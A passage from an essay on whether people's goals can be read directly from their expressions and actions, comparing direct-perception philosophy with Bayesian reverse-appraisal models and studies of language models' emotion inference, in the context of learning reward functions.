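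If Mara's grimace is sincere, it gives her companion a better reason to believe that she dislikes the soup than a faked grimace could, even if the fake would have looked the same. McDowell needs only to deny that the companion sees just a look in the sincere case because a faked grimace can look the same. He doesn't need to claim that the grimace is part of her distaste.

### Why context need not mean inference

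Dan Zahavi, another defender of direct perception, thinks context can affect what we understand about someone without our having to infer it. As Spaulding reports his point, seeing a coffee cup also depends on background knowledge, the surroundings and complicated processing in the brain, but we don't infer the cup. On his view, the friend's knowledge of the recommendation, which the stranger in the canteen lacks, doesn't show that the friend infers Mara's politeness.

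Spaulding offers an analogy with speech. Someone who knows English hears what a speaker means without first noting the sounds and then working out the words. The listener took years to learn English and still depends on that knowledge, but it has changed what they hear, and they don't use it as a premise each time. Zahavi can say the same about the friend's knowledge of Mara.

Spaulding describes a brain-imaging study which suggests that context may affect our response to an action at an early stage. Participants watched three-second films of tea things alone, a hand grasping a cup against a bare background, and a hand doing the same among tea things. Activity in areas with mirror neurons, which fire both when we act and when we watch others act, was strongest during the third film. Telling half of the participants to attend to the intention made no difference. Context evidently affected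 their response without deliberate effort, although an automatic inference could produce the same result.

Krueger and Overgaard propose distinguishing perception from inference by what happens when we learn something new. We can generally stop ourselves from drawing a conclusion once we have good evidence against it. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after we have measured both. A photograph of an angry face passes this test for perception, since the face still looks angry after we learn that it belongs to an actress following instructions. If we turn the photograph upside down, we have to rely more on noting the curve of the mouth and the angle of the eyebrows to recognise the anger.

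The test seems to count against Zahavi, because he allows background knowledge to influence what we perceive, whereas the angry look resists it. Krueger and Overgaard have a partial answer. They accept that other information might make the same face strike us as vengeful, hateful or perhaps disgusted, but strongly suspect that nothing could make it look happy. Knowledge may therefore change how an expression looks within a range, without changing its general character. Learning about the recommendation might make Mara's grimace look more like disappointment, but it wouldn't make it look like delight. For someone worried about sign flips, this range matters more than the exact emotion. The test supports the claim that we perceive an angry look, but Krueger and Overgaard acknowledge that it fits Smith's view of expression as well as their own.

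The disagreement is also partly about the meaning of "inference". According to Spaulding, defenders of the view deny that we infer mental states from behaviour, even subconsciously, but they don't explain what counts as an inference.

### The argument for a goal-learner

Combined and applied to goals, the three versions support an argument like this:

1. We ordinarily perceive other people's behaviour as purposeful and expressive, and do not start from bare movement.
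2. In good conditions we thereby perceive the other person's mental state, either because the behaviour is part of it or because the state is manifest in the behaviour.
3. Dependence on context, background knowledge and brain processing does not make this perception an inference.
4. So we can sometimes know another person's mental state without inferring it from their behaviour.
5. A person's goal is one of the states that we can know in this way.
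6. So the goal was never a hidden variable, and anyone who asks how to recover it from behaviour has misdescribed the problem.

Krueger comes closest to the sixth step, since he concludes that, from a phenomenological perspective, there is no problem of other minds once we reject the unobservability principle. Spaulding attributes much the same conclusion to direct perception theories in general. Gallagher and Hutto hold that in most social situations we needn't look for a belief or desire hidden in the other person's mind. McDowell's argument reaches only the fourth step, because it is about what entitles us to knowledge.

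*Epistemic Elitism and Other Minds* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The psychological claim is that we perceptually experience other people as being in particular mental states. The epistemological claim concerns whether such experiences justify our beliefs about those states. Together they imply that our access to other minds is at least sometimes perceptual, which again leads to step four.

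Steps four and six differ by more than the mention of goals, since a state that we can sometimes see might be hidden at other times. But someone who wants to learn Mara's goal may not need step six. If her companion really sees, even once, that she dislikes what she is eating, that could show which of her expressions signal dislike and which signal liking. The companion could then use that occasion to interpret others, just as one expert known to be reliable fixes the sign for the rest.

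### Which mental states are visible

The fifth step depends on which mental states we can see. Basic emotions such as anger and disgust are the least contested examples, followed by intentions in action. Spaulding thinks these intentions may be the best candidate, because intending to do something is conceptually tied to doing it. Beliefs, most desires and complex emotions such as guilt have no such tie to particular behaviour. Krueger still counts some desires as visible, such as a friend's desire for a beer as he opens the fridge and reaches for a bottle.

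Gallagher makes the broadest claim, that perception gives us enough to understand others in most everyday encounters. Krueger and Overgaard think this is overstated, citing strangers in unfamiliar settings and people with hidden motives. Krueger, writing alone in 2012, limits the claim to some mental states, or some parts of them, at some times, and he concedes in a later chapter that ulterior motives, irony and jealousy often require other methods. Spaulding argues that the whole view is either banal or implausible. Osler replies that Spaulding has not shown that it must be restricted to motor intentions and current emotions. McDowell's argument doesn't settle which kinds of state can be manifest.

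Defenders of this view mostly give examples of what someone feels or is doing at the time. A reward function covers much more, including how Mara would rank dishes at lunches she will never eat. Her companion can plausibly see her distaste for this spoonful, but that would not show whether she took the soup from habit, by mistake or to be polite. Gallagher could add that a friend who was at the counter saw the politeness too, but a lasting wish to please people would be visible only over many such lunches.

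## The view that expression is evidence under a model of the mind

An observer who can't directly see what Mara wants might still infer it from her face. People who dislike a dish often grimace when they eat it, and people who like it seldom do, so a grimace makes dislike more probable. Computational cognitive scientists, who build mathematical models of how people think, hold that we interpret expressions in roughly this way. On their account, a person's beliefs and desires cause an emotional reaction, which causes an expression. An observer with a rough model of these causes can reason backwards from the expression to the beliefs and desires. These scientists agree with the sceptic that the observer needs a linking assumption, but add that people have many such assumptions and use them consistently.

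### Reverse appraisal

The causal model comes from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which people's emotions depend on how they evaluate events. For example, they may consider whether an event helps them get what they want, whether they expected it, and who caused it. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, who has applied to a local state college and a private one. The private college accepts her, the state college rejects her, and she is disappointed. A friend who didn't know which college Amy preferred can now infer that it was the state college.

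Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review work on this kind of inference, which Celso de Melo and colleagues named "reverse appraisal". They write it as a case of Bayes' rule:

P(b,d | e,o) ∝ P(e | b,d,o) · P(b,d)

Here b is the person's beliefs, d their desires, o the outcome and e the emotion (e no longer means the expression rule). The last term, the prior, is how probable a combination of beliefs and desires was before the observer learnt of the emotion. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the emotion would be if the person had those beliefs and desires and met that outcome. The observer multiplies the two for every combination, then rescales the results to add up to one.

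An observer usually sees an expression x and has to guess the emotion behind it. Ong and colleagues therefore add up the possibilities:

P(b,d | x,o) ∝ P(b,d) · Σₑ P(x | e) · P(e | b,d,o)

If Mara grimaces, she may be disgusted, in pain or joking. Each emotion is weighted by how likely the soup was to cause it and how likely that emotion was to make her grimace. Together, the two terms inside the sum form a probabilistic expression rule. Under this rule, a face can make a goal somewhat less probable, whereas under a fixed rule it can only exclude the goal or leave it possible. The desire d concerns only whether the person wanted this outcome, so it is much narrower than a reward function.

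De Melo and colleagues studied a case in which the choices were the same and only the faces differed. As Ong and colleagues describe it, two players each chose between an option that benefited both and a selfish one. After both players cooperated, some participants saw their partner smile and others saw their partner frown. Participants inferred from these expressions whether the partner meant to cooperate or compete, which influenced how they played afterwards.

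### Grace and John

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people's inferences fit a fuller formula, which includes what the person did and allows for two reactions:

P(B,D | A,O,R₀,R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B,D,A,O) · P(R₀ | B,D,A) · P(A | B,D) · P(B,D)

B and D are again belief and desire, A is the action and O the outcome. R₀ is the person's reaction to the outcome they expect, and R₁ their reaction to the actual one. The factor P(A | B,D) serves as a planner, giving the probability that someone with this belief and desire would act this way. Wu and colleagues assume that people tend to do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. When the person doesn't act, or the observer sees only one reaction, the corresponding factor drops out.

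In the first story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route that her coworker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. John then turns out to be alive or dead. Wu and colleagues made a photograph of Grace's face for each of the eight combinations of desire, belief and outcome by blending standard expressions. Grace looked pleased if she got what she wanted and displeased if she didn't. They mixed in surprise if the outcome contradicted her belief.

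In Experiment 1, 57 people rated how plausible each combination of Grace's belief and desire was before she reacted. Another 45 were told what she believed and wanted and what had happened to John, and rated how plausible her facial expression was. The researchers put both sets of ratings into the formula to predict what observers would infer. A third group of 52 people saw only the outcome and Grace's reaction, and judged what she had believed and wanted.

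The third group worked out Grace's desire in every condition but rated the correct combination of belief and desire highest in only two of the eight. The formula predicted their successes and failures with a correlation of .954. They had trouble with her beliefs because surprise was weak evidence of what she had believed. The people who rated the faces found surprise about as plausible when Grace had expected the outcome as when she hadn't. Yet a separate group who saw the faces without the story could tell which ones looked surprised.

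Experiment 2a added a photograph of Grace's face from before she learnt what had happened to John. This time, participants rated the correct combination highest in all eight conditions, and the correlation with the model was .953. If Grace looks happy while she waits and unhappy at the news, she must have expected the other outcome. If her mood stays the same, she was probably right. Experiment 2b used unblended expressions and had similar results, with participants succeeding in 11 of 12 conditions.

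The same reasoning applies in the canteen. If Mara had looked pleased as she carried the soup to the table and then grimaced at the first spoonful, we would suspect that she had misjudged it. If she had looked glum throughout, it would be more likely that she had chosen it out of habit or politeness.

### When actions make no sense

In Experiments 3 and 4, Grace causes the outcome. She and John are visiting a chemical factory, where she finds an unlabelled container of white powder and puts some in his coffee. Depending on the condition, she believes the powder is sugar or believes it is poison, and she wants John to live or wants him to die. Her action makes sense in half the conditions, such as when she wants him to live and thinks the powder is sugar, but not in the other half, such as when she wants him to live and thinks it is poison.

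Participants in Experiment 3 saw only Grace's reaction to the outcome. When her action made sense, they could work out both her belief and her desire, which people in Experiment 1 had mostly failed to do. When it didn't make sense, they still identified her desire from her face, but assumed she held whichever belief would have made the action reasonable. If Grace looked pleased and surprised that John had survived, they inferred that she wanted him to live and had thought the powder was sugar, even though this belief would have made his survival unsurprising. The model's inferences contained the same mistake, and their correlation with participants' judgements was .985.

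Participants in Experiment 4 saw both reactions, which had been enough in Experiment 2a. They again did well when the action made sense. When it didn't, they rated the correct combination above all the others in only one of four conditions. The correlation between their ratings and the model was .950.

The mistakes mainly concerned beliefs, which is encouraging for someone trying to learn goals. Grace's action was the same in every condition, so only her face and the outcome could show what she wanted, and participants usually got this right. The mistakes still matter because people sometimes act against their own desires. Wu and colleagues mention coercion, addiction and compulsion, and suggest that observers may then invent beliefs that make the action look sensible. Someone who watches Mara take the soup and grimace might correctly infer that she dislikes it, but conclude that she mistook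 it for a nicer one. If she knew what it was and took it from habit, the observer would have the wrong model of her planner.

Wu and colleagues also compared their model with simpler ones. A model that ignored Grace's reactions did badly, with correlations between .085 and .528 across the experiments. One that ignored her action did better, reaching .843 in Experiment 3 and .893 in Experiment 4, and was reliably worse than the full model only in Experiment 3. A third model, with no causes in it, learnt direct associations between visible features and people's judgements. Its median correlation on conditions it had not been trained on was .583, compared with .957 for the full model. Wu and colleagues conclude that people rely on a causal model of other minds. The comparison is a little unfair to associative learning, however, since this model had only 33 conditions to learn from at a time.

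### Where the likelihoods come from

These experiments show how people make inferences from faces, but not that real faces reveal goals. Wu and colleagues built Grace's faces on the premise that people look pleased when they get what they want. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the belief and desire they had built the face from. The likelihoods came from human judges, so the high correlations mean that one group's reasoning from minds to faces was consistent with another group's reasoning from faces to minds. The reasoning would be just as consistent if both groups shared the same false ideas about faces.

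The researchers intended a surprised face to mean that Grace's belief was false, but the judges disagreed. The model used the judges' ratings, and its predictions matched what other participants inferred. It didn't matter for predicting people's inferences whether the researchers or the judges were right about surprise.

A version of Experiment 3 used short films of a professional actor who didn't know the hypotheses, and the correlation was .908. The films replaced the researchers' premise with the actor's own idea of how Grace would look, but the actor still knew what Grace was supposed to believe and want. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who gets what they want by doing wrong may look remorseful, which is an exception to their premise.

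Ong and colleagues call the observer's causal model an "intuitive theory" and warn that it may not reflect how emotions actually work. The model also takes time to develop. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, could use an adult's reactions to work out that she liked a food the child disliked. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) found that even adults were "remarkably poor" at telling which events had caused the spontaneous reactions of real game-show contestants.

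### Goals the observer has not considered

Reverse appraisal can find only desires that the observer has thought of. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show how much this matters. They worked in the forward direction, predicting which emotions observers would expect someone to feel, and so modelled the likelihood term that reverse appraisal needs.

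Their setting was *Split or Steal*, a contest from a British game show in which two players each secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model first infers from a player's choice what the player probably wanted and expected the opponent to do. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome to the player is

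(weight on money × money won) − (weight on having more × how far ahead) − (weight on having less × how far behind)

where money won counts relative to what the player expected to win. The fuller model adds a concern for what the audience will conclude about the player's values. It then compares the outcome with what the player wanted, with what the player expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it translates these comparisons into 20 emotions, using a translation learnt from the predictions of 554 people.

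Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against the predictions of 1,512 other people, who judged 20 players, each described by a photograph and an occupation. The full model scored .854 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. When it could not use a player's choice to infer the player's wants and beliefs, it scored .762. A version in which players cared only about money scored .663. The gap was wider when the models predicted how emotions would differ between particular players in the same situation. The full model then scored .439, and the other two scored .089 and .116, respectively. As with Grace, these scores measure agreement with observers, and Houlihan and colleagues say they did not test whether the observers were right about real emotions.

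Observers expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half the pot as from one who stole and took all of it. Someone who assumed that players want only money would therefore misread a splitter's delight. Similarly, an observer who considers only Mara's tastes in food will attribute her grimace to them and never discover that she took the soup to please her companion.

### Language and vision models

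Gandhi and colleagues tested whether AI models trained on large amounts of text and images can make the same inferences. They generated 1,280 questions from stories like Amy's and collected answers from 567 people. Each question about a goal gave the outcome, the character's emotion and how much control the character felt, and offered two possible goals. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people 71 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 89 per cent of the time when told to reason step by step. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 86 per cent of the time.

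In further experiments, Gandhi and colleagues added computer-generated faces. The faces raised models' agreement with the majority of participants by about nine percentage points when the models named the character's emotion, but agreement fell when the models had to infer how the character had appraised the event. The researchers had scored all answers against the majority because the emotions they first assigned from appraisal theory often differed from people's answers. In one set of stories, the theory matched the majority's choice of emotion only 41 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 69 per cent of the time. Psychologists' likelihoods can therefore differ substantially from ordinary people's.

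In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) gave three small open models and OpenAI's o3-mini stories based on *Split or Steal* and similar dilemmas. When the models had to choose which of six emotions a character would feel, they agreed with appraisal theory 52 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The researchers then gave them 150 prompts that stated only the emotion, and asked what had happened and how the character saw it. The models linked joy more than anger to getting what one wants, which is the first distinction a goal-learner needs. But they tended to explain anger, disappointment and regret alike by supposing that the character had cooperated and been betrayed, and they could not reliably tell whom the character held responsible.

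Both studies used models that have since been superseded, and Yeo and Jaidka's models had only text, with no expression to interpret. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 646 videos and 3,746 questions and found a substantial gap between the models and people. The models often treated the emotion a person displayed as the emotion that person felt. In one video, a customer tells a shop employee that he is going to steal some shoes, and the employee stays friendly. Someone who looked only at the employee's manner would conclude that the exchange was pleasant.

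Li and colleagues improved the results with a method that first lists what happens, then works out what each event means to each character, including whether the character can cope with it. The model draws conclusions about feelings only after these steps, and it must cite the observations and appraisals that support each conclusion. The method beat every other model they tested on all five of their tasks. This suggests that an explicit model of appraisal helps a machine interpret expressions, at least as judged by the benchmark's own annotations.

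### Mara's grimace in numbers

Suppose an observer thinks Mara is equally likely to prefer soup or salad. To allow for habit, mistakes and politeness, the observer assumes that she takes soup with probability 0.8 if she prefers it and 0.4 if she prefers salad. When she takes the soup, the odds that she prefers it become 0.8 to 0.4, a probability of about 67 per cent.

She then tastes it and grimaces. Suppose she would grimace with probability 0.1 if she prefers soup and 0.6 if she prefers salad. The observer multiplies the probabilities for each preference:

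- Prefers soup: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Prefers salad: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The probability that she prefers soup is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.24), or 25 per cent, so the grimace has reversed the conclusion the observer drew from her choice.

If we reverse the assumption about her face, so that she grimaces with probability 0.6 when she prefers soup and 0.1 when she prefers salad, the products become 0.48 and 0.04. The same grimace now makes it 92 per cent probable that she prefers soup. An observer who is unsure which assumption is right can average the two, weighting each by how much they trust it.

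| What the observer assumes about Mara's face | Probability that she prefers soup |
|---|---|
| Nothing (uses only her choice) | 67% |
| It is sincere | 25% |
| It is sincere with 90% probability, otherwise reversed | 35% |
| It is equally likely to be sincere or reversed | 67% |
| It is reversed | 92% |

Salad is still the better guess about Mara's preference if the observer is only 90 per cent confident that her face is sincere. But an observer who thinks sincere and reversed faces equally likely learns nothing about her preference from the grimace. The observer does become more confident that her face is reversed, with the probability rising from 50 to 62 per cent, because she is expected to take what she likes more often than not and a grimace at the dish she took is therefore slight evidence against sincerity.

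Even that small lesson depends on the assumption about her choices. Suppose we reverse both assumptions, as in the sign flip, so that Mara takes soup with probability 0.4 when she prefers it and 0.8 when she prefers salad, and grimaces more at food she likes. The products are then 0.24 for soup and 0.08 for salad, so the probability that she prefers soup is 75 per cent instead of 25. Her choice and grimace were equally probable under both pairs of assumptions, so an observer who was undecided between the pairs remains undecided, and thinks she is equally likely to prefer soup or salad. Most of us would dismiss the second pair because we have never met anyone like that, but that judgment relies on what we already believe the people we have met wanted.

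## Whether seeing an intention removes the need for a linking assumption

In the numerical example above, an observer who thinks Mara's face is equally likely to be sincere or reversed learns nothing about her tastes from her grimace. Her companion might find this absurd, because anyone at the table can see that she dislikes the soup. If the companion sees her dislike directly, a linking assumption may seem unnecessary. Whether it is unnecessary depends on what "directly" means, since "sees directly" can express at least three different claims.

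### Experience, justification and reliability

One claim is that the companion isn't aware of inferring anything and simply seems to see that Mara dislikes the soup. Spaulding points out that people who reject direct perception can accept this description of the experience, and probably do. The experience can also mislead. Meyer and Baggs describe a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around an empty rectangle. The viewers spontaneously described characters with personalities and complex goals, although the shapes had no goals.

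Another claim is about justification. Philosophers call a belief "basic" if it doesn't need other beliefs to justify it. The belief that there is a cup on the desk may be an example. Spaulding uses a test from the philosopher Jack Lyons, who holds that a perceptual belief is basic if the right kind of system produces it. The system must get its lowest-level input from the sense organs, and the person must have no direct voluntary control over its inputs. Its intermediate steps must not be conscious beliefs, and it must not take beliefs as input. It must also have developed through the normal interplay of learning and innate constraints. *Epistemic Elitism and Other Minds* separates psychological claims from epistemological ones, and these correspond roughly to the claims about experience and justification.

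The remaining claim is that the signal varies reliably with the mental state, so that people make this face when they dislike their food and not when they like it.

Identifiability depends on which goals fit the possible observations, not on how the observer forms beliefs, so only the reliability of the observations matters. Suppose the companion sees Mara's dislike at once, while a researcher measures the angle of her brows and looks it up in a table. Both can be right if people make this face only when they dislike their food, but if people make it just as often when they like their food, the companion will be wrong as often as the researcher. Someone reading a thermometer also has to infer the temperature from the height of the liquid, and can do so reliably because the liquid expands with heat.

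Reliability isn't quite enough, since the observer must also match the right face with the right goal. Someone who perceives directly does this without holding any belief about the match. A grimace gives the companion an impression of dislike, never of pleasure, so in effect the companion considers only one expression rule. The grimace then rules out some of Mara's possible goals, but the wrong ones if her face follows a different rule. The linking assumption therefore still has to be true, even though the companion doesn't have to believe it.

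Defenders of direct perception can fairly call the claim about justification progress, because it explains how people can know that a friend is upset without defending a general premise about faces. Plenty of people couldn't defend one, and if they had to, they would hardly ever know how a friend felt. But the claim doesn't let a grimace rule out any goal that it wouldn't have ruled out anyway.

### Spaulding's dilemma

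Spaulding asks which intentions we are supposed to see. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, she distinguishes three kinds. A future-directed intention is a conscious decision to do something later, such as phoning one's father on his birthday. It leaves the details open and need not show in behaviour. A present intention fills in some of those details, such as phoning him here and now, on this phone. A motor intention guides the movement itself, such as how a finger presses a key, mostly outside awareness.

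Mara might have all three. In the morning she decides to be agreeable at lunch, at the counter she decides to take the soup her companion recommended, and then her hand closes around the bowl.

According to Spaulding, only motor intentions fit the direct perception view, because the movement is their outward part and we automatically see a hand as grasping or pushing. But the view then amounts to the modest claim that we anticipate the next movement in a sequence, which even a modern follower of Descartes, who thinks we know other minds only by inference, could accept. Spaulding considers it highly implausible that we see the other two kinds of intention. Someone can sincerely intend to phone their father now and show no sign of it, because the phone is missing or something distracts them. Even if they reach for the phone, an observer who knows it is the father's birthday could think of several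 other reasons for reaching.

She also applies Lyons's test to a woman rummaging in her purse at a restaurant. An observer can choose whether to wonder what the woman is doing. If they notice that the waiter has just brought the bill, they may conclude that she is looking for her wallet. This process is voluntary, at least partly conscious and based on other beliefs, so it doesn't produce a basic belief.

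The restaurant example shows only that we sometimes infer a present intention when it isn't obvious, which is too little to support Spaulding's conclusion. We also sometimes have to work out that a shape in a dim room is a cup, but it doesn't follow that we rely on inference to recognise a cup in good light. The phone example is harder to answer because it concerns how reliably intention and behaviour are connected.

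The modest claim helps very little in learning Mara's goal. An observer who sees her motor intention to pick up the bowl learns that she is taking the soup, which is already in the record of her choices. Basic emotions are a more useful example, because her disgust isn't in that record. Spaulding thinks it plausible that we perceive basic emotions directly, in the sense that our beliefs about them are basic.

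### The surgeon and the sadist

In *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod argue that rehearsing other people's movements in our own motor system, with the help of mirror neurons, is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding their minds. Jacob retells their thought experiment in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?* (2008). Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are the same man. As Jekyll, he is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. As Hyde, he is a sadist who performs the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but have had no anaesthetic. His motor intentions are the same in both cases, but as Jekyll he wants to cure the patient, and as Hyde he wants to enjoy the victim's pain.

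An observer who rehearsed the cut perfectly would still not know which of them was holding the scalpel. Jacob gives two other examples. Someone who presses a light switch may want to turn the light on or off. When Jill points at her watch in front of Bill at a party, she may mean that she wants to leave or that the watch is wrong. Rehearsal doesn't seem necessary either, since 12-month-old children preferred a shape that seemed to help a circle up a slope to one that seemed to hinder it, and they are unlikely to have rehearsed a triangle's motion.

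Jacob suggests instead that once the observer has some idea of the agent's intention, mirror neurons help to predict which movement will carry it out. This could explain why the films of the tea things produced the strongest response when viewers saw both the hand and its setting. The viewers may have worked out the intention from the setting first.

The case of Jekyll and Hyde is a problem for direct perception as well as for theories of rehearsal, if the perceiver has only the movement to go on. It is also more ordinary than a sign flip, in which someone pursues his goal backwards, because Jekyll and Hyde are both competent and want different things.

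Defenders of direct perception reply that nobody looks at a hand in isolation, because we perceive an action together with its setting. A visitor to Jekyll's operating theatre would see an anaesthetist and an unconscious patient, while a visitor to Hyde's cellar would see neither. Zahavi's comparison with seeing a coffee cup supports this reply.

The reply works for the case as Jacob and Jeannerod tell it. But suppose Hyde enjoys cutting people more than hurting them, takes a job at the hospital, and has his patients anaesthetised because the hospital requires it. An observer would see the same scene with either man. Including the setting in what we perceive helps only if the setting differs when the goal differs, so this reply also depends on reliability.

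One could also argue that the movements would differ, since experiments suggest that what people plan to do with an object affects how they reach for it. Jekyll's grip might differ slightly from Hyde's, which would make the movement more informative whether observers perceived the difference directly or inferred it.

Critics may still suspect that a visitor to an operating theatre relies on a theory about hospitals. Gallagher answers that culture and experience can change perception itself. The brain adapts to what it often encounters, and an area that responds to faces can also respond to the fronts of cars. Someone who has grown up around hospitals may therefore see an operation as an operation, without inferring this from a belief about surgery.

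Experience can distort perception. People are worse at recognising emotions in members of other cultures, and their brains can respond less to the pain of someone from another racial group. Defenders of direct perception think these findings are compatible with their view, because culture can change what people perceive without making them rely on a theory to understand it. If they are right, as they may well be, a prejudiced observer would fail to see a stranger's pain without reasoning badly, and would have no conscious premise to correct. Upbringing can give observers true or false linking assumptions that they may not notice.

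### Parts that belong to more than one state

Krueger and Overgaard's version of the view seems to need no linking assumption, because it treats the grimace as part of the distaste. The main objection so far came from McNeill, who pointed out that seeing a part doesn't always mean seeing the whole. *McNeill on Embodied Perception Theory* (2014) replies that his objections to this version are inconclusive. Even if that is right, the same part can belong to different wholes. Lowered brows and a raised lip may be part of distaste, part of the pain of a burnt tongue or part of a joke, and someone who sees only the face doesn't learn which.

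The best answer is that we see more than one part. Meyer and Baggs discuss a proposal to treat emotions as Gestalts, wholes whose arrangement gives their parts new qualities. Their example is a melody, which stays the same in another key even though all the notes have changed. On this proposal, joy includes a particular kind of smile, wrinkled and glowing eyes, a relaxed posture and certain words, all in a context. A dozen notes in order usually belong to only one melody, even though each note occurs in many. Mara's grimace might fit several states, but together with the flat "fine" and a bowl left almost full, it might fit only dislike of the soup.

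That may be true of many emotions, but calling them Gestalts doesn't show that it is. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the alphabet song have the same tune, so the tune alone doesn't identify the song. Meyer and Baggs accept that people can perceive emotions in this way only if a specific pattern exists, and that finding one is extremely difficult.

The part-whole version also does less to rule out the sign flip than it seemed to. If a grimace is by nature part of distaste, nobody can grimace from pleasure, but someone feeling pleasure might still make a movement that looks just like a grimace. An observer would then have to wonder whether Mara's movement was a grimace at all. Krueger and Overgaard could reply that such look-alikes are improbable in human beings, and point to the people whose emotions faded when their faces were paralysed. This is a good reply, but it uses evidence to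 defend a linking assumption and doesn't show that we can do without one.

### Pretence

McDowell would object to requiring the companion to rule out look-alikes first, because he thinks a sincere grimace gives a better reason for belief than a fake that looks the same.

Suppose the companion sees Mara grimace at her food a hundred times in a year. Ninety of the grimaces are sincere, and ten are jokes that the companion doesn't recognise. McDowell can say that the companion knows on ninety occasions that Mara dislikes her food, and only seems to know on the other ten. But the companion offers to swap dishes all hundred times, and ten of the offers are mistakes. If half the grimaces were jokes, fifty offers would be mistakes. The companion needs some idea of how often Mara is joking to decide whether to act on a grimace, and can't get it from how a single grimace looks.

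McDowell's best answer is that he was asking a different question. Someone can see a cup without first ruling out a hologram, and an ability that sometimes fails can still give us knowledge when it works. This seems right, so the possibility of pretence doesn't refute him. But his account explains the knowledge the companion has when the ability works, and someone who has to choose a rule for interpreting faces also needs to know how often it works.

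Meyer and Baggs are more optimistic that observers can detect pretence. They cite a study by Morris and Lewis, who showed people videos of football players falling over after a tackle. Some falls were genuine, and others were by players who had been told to pretend. The viewers mostly agreed about which players were pretending, and they were mostly right. A pretending player may fall a moment too late, roll further than the tackle would have sent them, or clutch their face after a blow to the chest. Meyer and Baggs conclude that players who pretend can't help producing information about the deceit.

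If so, some of McDowell's bad cases don't look exactly like good ones, and a careful observer can rely on appearances more often. But gravity and momentum limit how a body can fall after a collision in a way that they don't limit how someone says a polite "fine". Mara has also probably practised saying it more than most footballers have practised diving.

### Gibson's information

Meyer and Baggs want to base direct perception on the psychologist James J. Gibson's work. He held that the light reaching our eyes has a structure that depends on our surroundings, and that we perceive the surroundings by picking up this structure, without adding a mental model. Meyer and Baggs illustrate this with Brett Fajen's example of a cyclist approaching a junction as a vehicle crosses the road ahead. From the cyclist's position, the vehicle is moving left, so a cyclist who keeps the same heading will pass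 to the right of it. The cyclist can use this movement to steer without calculating anyone's path.

In 1951 Gibson asked how we perceive that one person is being kind to another. He proposed that researchers look for whatever we pick up in the situation when we perceive it correctly. Meyer and Baggs want to find variables that "lawfully specify" people's emotional states, as the vehicle's movement specifies where the cyclist will pass.

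For a signal x to specify a goal R in this strict sense, x must occur only when the person has R. The probability of x is then zero under every other goal, so by Bayes' rule, observing x makes R certain as long as R had any nonzero prior probability. An observer who responds correctly to x doesn't need likelihoods or a theory of mind.

But "x occurs only when the person has R" is itself a linking assumption, and a stronger one than the Bayesian models use, since they allow for exceptions. Gibson's approach treats it as a fact about the environment rather than a belief of the observer, and the observer will go wrong if it is false. Meyer and Baggs say that the viability of their approach "hinges on" whether such variables exist and whether social animals use them, and they leave finding them to future work.

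The change is useful because researchers can investigate a fact about the environment. For the cyclist, they can measure where everyone is and compare the measurements with the view from the saddle. To find out whether a facial pattern specifies dislike, they would need some other way of telling who dislikes what. Morris and Lewis had one because they knew what each player had been told to do, but Mara's tastes in soup don't come from instructions, so researchers can't check them that way.

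Meyer and Baggs also recommend that researchers assume nobody has looked hard enough when the perceptual basis of some social ability hasn't yet been found. This assumption may keep researchers looking, but it isn't evidence that such a basis exists.

For intentions, Meyer and Baggs draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional only under certain descriptions. Someone who eats a cookie may be satisfying their hunger, stealing a colleague's dessert and increasing the country's demand for cookies, but they needn't intend all three. Anscombe picks out the intended descriptions by asking "Why?" and seeing which answers give the person's reason for acting. Meyer and Baggs take her view to mean that the intention is in the action, where other people can perceive it. But all three descriptions fit the same visible eating. The person knows which of them gives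 the reason without observing anything, and it isn't obvious that anyone else can learn this from the light reflected off the cookie.

### Why people can read one another

People understand each other well, even if doing so depends on assumptions that nobody states. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes this success to evolved empathy machinery. He thinks of it as a module that takes in someone's behaviour and estimates what they want. People have similar modules, so they tend to reach similar conclusions.

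Let h be what other people can observe of Mara's behaviour, and let h* be Mara's own record, which also includes her thoughts. Write E with a subscript for each person's module. For her companion C, a friend F and Mara herself, M, the claim is:

E_C(h) ≈ E_F(h) ≈ E_M(h*)

The companion and the friend agree because their modules are alike. Both also roughly agree with Mara, because she uses a similar module on herself. Their predictions about her tend to come true, since the abilities to read and predict people evolved together. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that nobody can infer goals from behaviour without assumptions, because human beings mostly share the assumptions they need. The modules work best in familiar situations and differ somewhat between people and cultures.

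Agreement alone wouldn't show that the modules are right, because observers can share a mistake. Mara's verdict adds evidence, since she has access to thoughts that the others don't. But she interprets those thoughts with the same kind of module, so her verdict isn't a completely independent check.

Someone who believes in direct perception could accept nearly all of this so far. The module works quickly, its owner isn't aware of any inference, and it gives good results among humans, so one could call it skilled perception.

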